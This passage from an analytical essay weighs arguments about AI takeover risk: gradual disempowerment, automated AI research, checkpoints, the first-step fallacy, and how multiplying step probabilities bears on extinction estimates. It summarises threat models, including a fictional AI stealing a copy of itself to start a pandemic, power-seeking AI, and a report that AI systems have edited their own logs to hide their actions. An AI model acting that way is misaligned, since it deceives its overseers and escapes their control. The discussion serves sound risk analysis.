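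A critic in the same debate answers that new conditions are dangerous only if they differ in a way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. That is correct, but the critic also grants that the power to take over would matter a great deal if an AI had been behaving well only because it was weak. The dragon example therefore shows that slow progress doesn't remove the risk, but not that the risk is high. Slow progress might also lower the risk, and one participant thought that three years with AI systems of roughly human ability would make a takeover about three times less likely.

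Some premises of the conditional claim have good support. AI companies say they want to build such systems, and engineers cannot tell how a model will behave from the billions of numbers that training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about lethal goals largely by analogy. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet humans crave ice cream, so training might produce goals that no developer intended. Kraus objects that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. He also doubts that a misaligned AI would win. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI steals a copy of itself and uses biology laboratories to start a pandemic, and better security might have prevented both.

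In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Analogies can show that a danger is worth investigating, but they are weak support for a probability that high.

### Giving away influence piece by piece

Gradual disempowerment fits Walton's scheme almost perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. A government funded by taxes on wages needs healthy and educated workers, and a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot. If AI systems replace the workers and the soldiers, people lose this leverage even though nobody set out to take it.

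All of this could happen even if every AI system accepted correction and did exactly what its owner asked. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster competitor, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defense may fall behind its rivals. As people come to expect a job to be automated, they also have less reason to train for it, which makes the next handover easier.

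This trend is a slippery slope because the same changes that drive it also weaken the means of stopping it. Suppose that voters ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would protect their standard of living, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for money, when the state used to depend on them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

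Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, which is Walton's control premise. They don't know when this will stop being true, and their open research questions include the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. This uncertainty is a weakness, but it is also what we would expect of people in a gray zone.

Kulveit and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the importance of human labor. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of national income for over a century. In states that live on oil revenue, the government needs its people less, and citizens who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics. But weak representation in an oil state is far from the end of the slope, where people can't afford food because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. And during the century when labor's share of income held steady, machines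 took over many tasks without making workers dispensable. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, whereas AI could compete with them in nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. This is a good reason to doubt that the past will repeat itself, but it is still a prediction about machines that don't yet exist.

The premise that people could not reverse the process has the least support. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and omit the resistance that makes things better. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines two decades later. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may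 help them organize, and that Europe, China and the United States will probably adopt the technology at different speeds.

These examples show that people do not passively accept every new technology, but they are less reassuring about whether resistance works. Jedlička says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. His discussion of lock-in also explains how a society can get stuck with an arrangement that isn't the best one, because changing it would waste earlier investments and require everyone to move at once. He shows that there are more possible futures than Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some avoid disempowerment and others lead to violent conflict, and he doesn't estimate how likely each is.

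### Automating AI research

The research race has moved furthest along its slope. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, cites a report that AI wrote 80% of the code base of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic want AI systems to soon do most of the work of developing better AI. Eventually, people would only read the results of experiments that AI systems had run.

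Companies have an obvious reason to do this, since whoever automates research first may pull ahead. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward that goal. The same companies warn that self-improving AI is dangerous, as Perrigo (2026) notes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*. Their warnings don't prove that the danger is real, but they suggest that recognizing a possible slippery slope isn't enough to make a company stop.

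The gray zone here is the quality of human review. A researcher who reads every line of code has control, and one who approves an AI's summary of another AI's experiment has much less, but there is no obvious point between them where control ends. Piper reports that current systems have sometimes edited their own logs to hide what they did, so reviewers may also be working from false records.

The loss-of-control part of Walton's scheme is harder to apply to AI, because the scheme describes a single agent such as Alice. An AI company could stop tomorrow by turning off its computers, but its competitors would carry on. Each company might therefore control its own research while nobody controls the race. It is unclear from Walton's definition which kind of control counts, but control over the race matters more for avoiding a catastrophe.

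The evidence for the last part of the slope is much weaker. Being able to write most of the code doesn't imply being able to decide which experiments are worth running, and faster research need not lead to superintelligence if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If it does lead there, the slope ends at the first step of the conditional claim, and the two versions form one longer argument. The race explains why somebody would build a superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it, and the conditional claim covers what would happen next.

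### Checkpoints and bright lines

The essay in Noema argues that people would notice the danger and intervene. It begins with the ways one species causes another's extinction: competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI systems do none of these on their own. People supply their electricity and chips, and the essay argues that a superintelligence would protect humans because it would depend on them, as humans depend on plants for oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, factories, ships and power plants. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so the essay predicts that this would take a long time and that people could reconsider at every major step.

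This reasoning overlaps with the argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" by Kulveit and colleagues. Both treat AI's dependence on human work as a protection, and the Noema article accepts that a superintelligence in a fully automated economy might decide that people were superfluous. They disagree about whether people would stop before the protection was gone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may see exactly what is happening and still take the next step, because refusing would mean losing a job, a market or a war.

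A checkpoint gives people an occasion to stop, but it is not by itself a bright line. "Don't fully automate the economy" is a poor rule because no single factory completes the process. "Never give an AI system control of nuclear weapons" is much better, and the Noema essay says that if governments are building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, people should do everything they can to stop them. The essay also points out that data centers don't build themselves. Large data centers are easy to see and count, so a limit on them could be a fairly clear line. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a similar limit on chips, although the Noema essay describes nuclear-style regulation as excessive.

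For the research race, people would need a line between assistance and full autonomy. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". A company could promise to stay short of full autonomy by having a person approve each new training run, but the approval could become a formality without technically breaking the promise.

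Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all the most promising checkpoint, but it works only if people recognize the danger and cooperate. Recognition is difficult because new models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Cooperation has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory paused. Swoboda and colleagues infer that laboratories are unlikely to act responsibly when far more money is at stake. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because few people had seen any serious harm from AI in 2023, and a disaster might change their minds.

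Kraus thinks this quite likely. He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for a story in which the world builds superintelligence without noticing the danger, and he expects job losses, scams or even AI-assisted terrorism to alarm the public first. An alignment researcher in the debate about the "non-review" similarly expects a series of growing failures, and says that if humanity fails, it will be because it missed many chances to succeed.

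One reply is that an AI capable of planning a takeover would have no reason to reveal itself early. The checkpoints would fail for this reason only if its less capable predecessors were just as good at hiding, which the researcher finds hard to believe. Another participant raises what seems a more serious worry, that developers may fix the visible behavior after each failure and then take the improved test scores as evidence that the underlying problem is gone.

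### The first-step fallacy

Even if nobody intervenes, the sequence might stop because it was never leading toward superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, raised this possibility in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He took the name from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had complained that AI researchers counted any improvement in their programs as progress toward human-level intelligence. Dreyfus compared these researchers to someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. His brother Stuart joked that, by the same logic, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

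Dreyfus also had a view about where progress in AI would stop. Early programs did well in tiny artificial worlds, such as a tabletop with colored blocks, where a programmer could write down every relevant fact. Nobody can do this for ordinary life. A guest at a birthday party knows without thinking that the child's age matters and that the color of the wrapping paper hardly does. Dreyfus believed that people have this sense of relevance because they have bodies and grow up among other people, and that no collection of facts and rules could replace it.

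Progress since then has seriously weakened this part of his case, because AI systems without bodies now hold sensible conversations about birthday parties and almost any other topic.

However, Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticizing. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and they did not grow out of hand-written rules about blocks. Many experts had misjudged which approach would succeed, and Collier notes that Yudkowsky was skeptical of neural networks for years. Experts could be wrong about the present approach too, but its long series of successes is much better evidence than a first step.

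That evidence comes only from progress that has already been made. To argue that AI will go far beyond human ability, MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that engineers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. These are good reasons to think that the human brain is not the upper limit, but they don't establish that current training methods will surpass it in every field, especially those where progress depends on slow physical experiments.

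Dreyfus's objection is strongest against the research race, which depends on present methods leading all the way to superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment requires only systems that are cheaper than people and good enough to replace them. The conditional claim is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so doubts about whether anyone can build one don't affect it.

People who think AI will be safe can also commit the fallacy. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and sent jealous, angry messages to a journalist. Collier points out that such hostility from chatbots is now extremely rare, which she takes as evidence that current safety techniques work reasonably well. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody should expect the techniques that worked on a chatbot in 2023 to work on much more capable and independent systems.

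## Whether many steps make the outcome improbable

The dismissal's third inference is that an AI catastrophe is improbable because each link in the chain needs a further human choice. It relies on the idea that an argument with many steps can fail in many places. The inference is partly right, and we can use probability theory to see how far it holds.

Call the steps S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. The chain rule gives the probability that all of them happen:

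P(all steps) = P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁) × P(S₃|S₁ and S₂) × …

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. No factor can exceed 1, so an extra step can lower the product but never raise it. How much it lowers the product depends on the factors:

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Five steps | Ten steps |
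|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |

An outcome that needs ten steps may be very likely or almost impossible, depending on how likely each step is. A step that needs a human choice isn't necessarily unlikely, because some choices are very predictable. Supermarkets will almost certainly open tomorrow, even though thousands of people have to decide to go to work first.

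The formula can also give the wrong answer if one uses the probability of each step considered alone. Suppose that five steps all depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control, and that it is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has a probability of 0.9, and if it is easy, 0.1. Each step considered alone then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. But the right answer is ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. The chain rule, applied correctly, gives the same answer. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second step rises to 0.82 and the later ones to about 0.9.

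### Two critics and their lists

The philosopher Paul Thagard replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in Psychology Today's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* (2025). He divides their scenario into five steps:

1. Researchers build computers that are more intelligent than any human.
2. The computers develop wants of their own.
3. These wants become too complicated for humans to understand, predict or control.
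4. The computers come to want a world without people, because people contribute nothing to their goals.
5. They kill everyone, perhaps with plagues or toxins.

Thagard asked ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini to evaluate the scenario, and all rated the fourth step the least plausible. Their agreement is weak evidence because the models share much of their training text.

This objection depends more on one weak step than on the number of steps. A chain is never more probable than its least probable step. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain has five steps, and that the fourth has a probability of 5% and the others 90% each. The product is about 3%, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the fourth step. If that step had a probability of 50%, the product would be about 33%.

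Thagard's fourth step is also stronger than the AI-risk argument requires. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an AI could harm people without hating them, simply because they compete with it for resources or try to stop it. Although Thagard considers extinction improbable, he regards AI safety as a serious problem that governments must address.

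The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* (2023), relies much more on the number of ways the argument could fail. He observes that skeptics need to be right about only one objection for the whole prediction to collapse. If there were ten objections, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. He then lists eight objections that he doesn't find crazy, with probabilities that he says he made up:

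| Reason there might be no catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns | 25% |
| Making AI do what people intend turns out to be easy | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI is benevolent, perhaps because reason leads to morality | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with humans and keep them around | 10% |
| AI systems keep one another in check | 10% |
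| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| Intelligence is a set of separate abilities, so the whole picture is mistaken | 35% |

The chance that all eight are false is 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 12%, as Hanania says. He then assumes a 40% chance that nobody can do anything about the danger and another 40% chance that politics will block any solution. This leaves a chance of 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 4%, of a catastrophe that people could prevent. The last two factors matter for deciding how much effort to spend, but they don't reduce the chance of the catastrophe itself, which is still 12% on Hanania's figures.

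That 12% is correct only if the eight objections are independent, and Hanania acknowledges that they may not be. He suggests that the objection about power-seeking may be part of the one about making AI do what people intend, and that the objections about diminishing returns and separate abilities are closely related. Counting each pair once, at the higher of its two probabilities, raises the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 22%.

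Hanania thinks that dividing the objections further would help his side, for example by listing every way in which researchers might make AI do what people intend. But if there is a 30% chance that getting AI to do what people intend is easy, all the ways it could be easy have a combined chance of 30%. Someone who lists three ways and gives each an independent 15% chance gets 39%, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

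Even so, Hanania thinks a 4% risk is high enough for people to work on, and he's glad that some do. He objects to people who call extinction more likely than not, and to government control of the industry, which he fears could delay great benefits. Bentham's Bulldog, another critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, is more alarmed, although his estimate is lower. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes him as putting the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He considers himself a "rosy optimist", but he tells his readers that a misaligned superintelligence is much more likely to kill them than a car accident is.

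### Carlsmith's six premises

People who are worried about AI multiply probabilities too. Carlsmith's report divides the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The table gives his original figures and the forecasters' median answers:

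| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
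| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage, on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith considered even 5% disturbingly high, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than is typical at Anthropic.

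The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. They mostly disagreed with him about the fifth, that people would fail to contain the damage, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Replacing only that estimate with his raises their product eightfold, to 1.7%. They also doubted that humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, perhaps because AI systems might create a good future by themselves. Someone who counts a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe by definition should put that premise at 100%, which gives 0.5% with their other estimates.

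The forecasters' overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their median answers. This gap could arise without anyone reasoning badly, because the forecasters who doubted one premise may have been confident about another, and medians from separate questions need not multiply to the median overall. The same group can therefore seem to support quite different numbers depending on how one combines its answers.

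Carlsmith's account also shows why the premises are correlated. He imagines that scientists create chimpanzees more intelligent than humans, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. The scientists initially keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory, but a politician who refuses their help may lose to one who accepts it, and during a pandemic there would be strong pressure to let them work on a vaccine. Advanced AI could be tempting in the same way. Its usefulness would give companies a reason both to build it and to deploy it despite doubts about its safety, so if one of these happens, the other is more likely to happen too.

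An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. Carlsmith expects that if AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, people might recall products, pass new laws or even agree on worldwide bans. People would be on guard after a trillion dollars of damage. The conditional probabilities may therefore be lower than they first seem, which critics sometimes forget when they complain that Carlsmith's method must understate the risk. However, he does treat his estimate as a lower bound, and it leaves out any catastrophe after 2070.

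### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should never estimate probabilities by listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and his main example is about politics.

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied that he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events,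 gave him about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky thinks Silver's main mistake was about conditional probabilities. If Trump won the early contests, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and this should have raised his chances in the later ones. Silver knew that probabilities can be conditional, but according to Yudkowsky, people who only imagine being surprised don't change their minds as much as people who actually are.

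Another common mistake is to treat an avoidable stage as necessary. The "Endgame" was supposed to be a fight at the party convention, but Trump had won enough delegates to avoid one. Yudkowsky adds that people like to give moderate probabilities, such as 50%, because high ones sound overconfident. To match the market's 75%, Silver would have needed something like 80% for one of the remaining stages and 90% for the other. A person who never goes that high can make almost anything look impossible by listing enough stages, and a skeptic has a motive to do so.

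Silver agreed that he had made a mistake, though he described it differently. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that the early odds were subjective guesses, not the output of a statistical model. Silver explained that the present nomination system dates only from 1972, which leaves little history to build a model on. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Giving Trump a 70% chance at each stage instead of 50% would have produced an overall chance of 12%, so fairly small errors at every stage can add up to a large one.

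Rejecting a whole method because of Trump's success would be rash, since events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. Silver had overcorrected in a similar way. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recalls that he once criticized experts for being too sure that another Republican, Herman Cain, would fail. Cain dropped out a month later. Silver said that he "over-learned" from this and became too sure that Trump would fail.

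Yudkowsky's other example is the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future doctors will be able to revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had used conditional probabilities, had considered other routes and found them much less likely, and had *wanted* cryonics to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he adds that thinking through each step helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go smoothly because one hasn't thought about what could go wrong.

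Kaufman is right that the method has advantages. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. But another saw a problem with Kaufman's estimate, which gave only about a 3% probability that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make a later revival more likely. It is very hard to adjust some thirty separate probabilities for a possibility like this.

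Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply stages therefore goes too far. The chain rule is a theorem, and someone who ignores it has to guess the final probability directly. That can lead to other errors, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than its ending alone, perhaps because the details make it easier to picture. A warning that depends on one long, specific story about the future deserves to be discounted.

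Another reason to take low estimates seriously comes from Bates, who argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that low-risk worlds are more likely than people think, because a single low probability anywhere in the chain makes the total low. Suppose there are six steps, and each independently has a true probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, but nobody knows which. In about two-thirds of the possible combinations, the risk is below 0.1%. In one combination out of 64, every step has a probability of 0.9 and the risk is 53%. The average risk is 1.6%. We would probably be quite safe in this example, but people who have to decide before they know which combination is real should use the average, as they would when buying insurance.

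### Counting the ways to survive

One commenter on Hanania's essay objected that the same method could prove the opposite, because AI might kill everyone in many ways and any one of them would be enough. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of catastrophe. A critic can object to this argument as Yudkowsky objected to Silver's. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a list of alternatives can inflate a probability just as a list of stages can shrink it. For example, if all ten routes require a superintelligence, they are not independent, and their combined probability cannot exceed the probability of a superintelligence.

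The terms for these two structures are "conjunctive" and "disjunctive". A conjunctive outcome needs every one of several conditions, and a disjunctive outcome needs only one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), treat survival as disjunctive. They think that humanity has four main ways to survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
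- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Only one of these has to work to prevent destruction. To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each will fail, given that the previous ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island that two shipping companies might visit. If the first company doesn't send a boat, the second may also be less likely to send one, because a storm could keep both away.

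They then work out the result for several imaginary people, whose estimates of success are in the middle columns:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
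| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks destruction is 6,561 times less likely than the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, which the optimist thinks is only about three times more likely (99.99% against 34.4%). They also say that someone who gives each way of surviving a probability between 5% and 25% should put the chance of destruction between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

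Neither slip affects their main conclusion, which is that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. They argue that anyone who puts it lower has to be very confident somewhere. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. The chance of destruction is then below 5% only if alignment or oversight has a better than 75% chance of succeeding in the remaining cases. This is a useful test of a skeptic's consistency, but a skeptic who thinks that AI systems will mostly do what they are told could easily put that chance above 75% and pass.

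Their 5% is also hard to compare with Carlsmith's, because he asks about the years up to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. The longer period is one of their main reasons for doubting that oversight can work. On their view, survival requires a long series of successes, because every safety measure has some weak point, such as a tired supervisor or an off switch that fails, and small risks accumulate. If the risk of destruction were 0.1% each year, the total risk over a thousand years would be 63%.

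The total risk is much smaller if people learn from experience. Suppose the annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years. The total then never reaches 10%, however long humanity lasts. Cappelen and colleagues reply that more powerful systems will keep bringing new dangers before safety methods catch up. That may be so, but it needs evidence about AI, and the number of steps in the chain is not such evidence.

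Hanania uses the same arithmetic as Cappelen and colleagues, though he reaches a different conclusion. Each of his eight objections is a way humanity might survive, and he multiplies the chances that each will fail. His 12% is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%. Anyone who wants a lower number can add another way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues mention a few that they leave out of their estimate, such as hostile AI systems being too busy fighting one another to destroy humanity. A fifth way with a 50% chance of success would reduce the moderate optimist's estimate to 3.1%. But if the moderate optimist already considered such conflicts when estimating the chance that oversight would succeed, adding them would count them twice.

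The same is true of stages on the way to a catastrophe. Suppose that the chance of anyone building a superintelligence is 50%, and a critic divides this step into finding the money, making enough chips and discovering the right methods. The three conditional probabilities must multiply to 50%, so if they are equal, each is about 79%. A critic who gives each of them 50% gets 12.5%. Dividing the step doesn't justify lowering the original estimate, though the critic may have discovered a good reason to lower it, such as chips being harder to make than anyone realized.

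*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's argument in this way. One of its separate claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. If the catastrophe requires this knowledge, Carlsmith's estimates should already account for the chance that AI systems will lack it, and if the catastrophe can happen without it, the claim's probability doesn't belong in the product.

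## Whether future scientific knowledge can be predicted

Anyone who gives a probability to the arrival of superintelligence is estimating what researchers will discover. The dismissal's fourth inference is that nobody can make such an estimate, because scientists' choices will depend on knowledge that nobody has yet.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought he had proved something very similar. Several recent critics of long-range forecasting build on his argument.

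### Popper's argument

Popper was writing against "historicism", his name for the view that social scientists should discover the laws of history and use them to foretell its course. His main example was Marxism, which holds that capitalism must break down and give way to socialism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted all such theories on purely logical grounds. His argument has five steps:

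1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling births. Marx's prediction had a further problem, because capitalists could read his books and try to correct the faults he expected to destroy capitalism. His prediction therefore became part of the new knowledge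 that defeated it. People who warn about AI likewise hope that others will act on their warnings and prevent the harm they predict.

The crucial step is the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest gives the example of the internet in *Can we predict the future course of history?* If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how the internet would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957 rather than a future discovery.

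Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. He published one in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited Alan Turing with the technique. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

The basic difficulty is that making a prediction takes work. Suppose a computer tries to predict everything it will have calculated by noon tomorrow. It must account for all its work until then, including the work of making this prediction. By the time it finishes, the events have happened. Adding a second computer to predict the first does not help if the two influence each other, because together they form one larger predictor with the same problem. Popper concluded that a whole society cannot predict its own future knowledge either.

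This is a good reason to think that nobody can predict all of their future knowledge, but it does not rule out predicting some of it. A chess computer that always moves within a minute can predict that it will have chosen a move a minute from now, even though it has not yet worked out which.

Popper also limited his conclusion. He accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. According to an essay from the Mises Institute, he approved of predictions of the form "if you want A, do B" and objected to those of the form "A will happen". McDonough gives the example of forecasting how specific tax cuts will affect growth. Economists can do this with some confidence for the next twelve months, but they could not say much about the next fifty years.

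Popper says his argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them. Some developments depend on new knowledge much less than others. For example, everyone who will turn forty in 2060 is already alive, so we can say roughly how many such people there could be. Building a superintelligence would certainly take new knowledge, so the argument does apply to it.

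### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that within ten years somebody will invent the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which in this case amounts to inventing it.

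MacIntyre applies this only to *radically* new concepts. People imagined flying machines long before anyone built one, but they only had to combine the idea of a bird with the idea of a machine. He also excludes lucky guesses. Jules Verne may have foretold the submarine, but MacIntyre is asking what people can predict on rational grounds.

Future science can depend on concepts so new that people today cannot even ask the questions it will study. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes the observation that the ancient Romans could not predict the effects of computers, because they had never thought of such machines. Aristotle, however clever, could not have wondered about quantum electrodynamics.

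Superintelligence is different, because people already have the concept. In 1965, I. J. Good described such a machine by what it would be able to do, without knowing how to build it. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could similarly have predicted that somebody would find a way to move heavy loads without carrying or dragging them. He would have been right without having invented the wheel or known that it would be the solution.

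MacIntyre himself makes a similar distinction about choices. He argues that people cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, and then considers a chess player whose identical twin always makes the same moves in the same positions. While deciding between moving his knight and his bishop, the player hears that his brother faced this position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not that he will move the knight. Whether a prediction is possible can therefore depend on how one describes the event.

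Other people can often predict a decision that the person making it cannot. MacIntyre replies that these observers cannot predict what they themselves will do when they haven't decided yet, and what they do may affect that person's choice. For example, an analyst may have a good idea of what an AI company will do next year but not know whether she will publish a report that changes its plans. MacIntyre concludes that human affairs are unpredictable to an important degree, a much weaker claim than that nobody can predict anyone's choices.

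MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can determine, for every formula in a sufficiently rich branch of mathematics, whether it is provable. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could predict even some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. This does not follow, because Church's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every formula. A mathematician with a nearly finished proof can reasonably expect to complete it, and the theorem does not prevent a program from recognizing such cases.

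### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch draws a related distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) between "prediction", meaning conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy", meaning claims to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they can explain how the moon moves. But people in 1900 could not say how likely nuclear power or the internet was, because they had not thought of either.

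This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to give every possible future a probability, since they will leave out whatever nobody has thought of. It is less serious for a forecast about one possibility that people can already describe. Unknown discoveries could still make superintelligence easier or harder to build, so a good forecaster would be less confident.

Deutsch does make some claims about future discoveries. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that machines able to think like people must be possible, but that building one will require a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people create explanations. In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a commentator on one of his talks complains that he warns against judging future technology by present ideas and then seems to do so himself.

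Other writers have turned Popper's argument against forecasts about AI. Perone, for example, compares the "exponential laws" of some futurists with the laws of history that Popper rejected. The most detailed attempt is Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), though its main target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Masrani contrasts the reasonable prediction that the sun will not explode tomorrow with the "completely nonsensical" one that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do any intellectual task a human can. In a companion essay, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Ben Chugg agrees that people cannot reliably influence the far future, but he mostly criticizes longtermism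 as a moral ideal.

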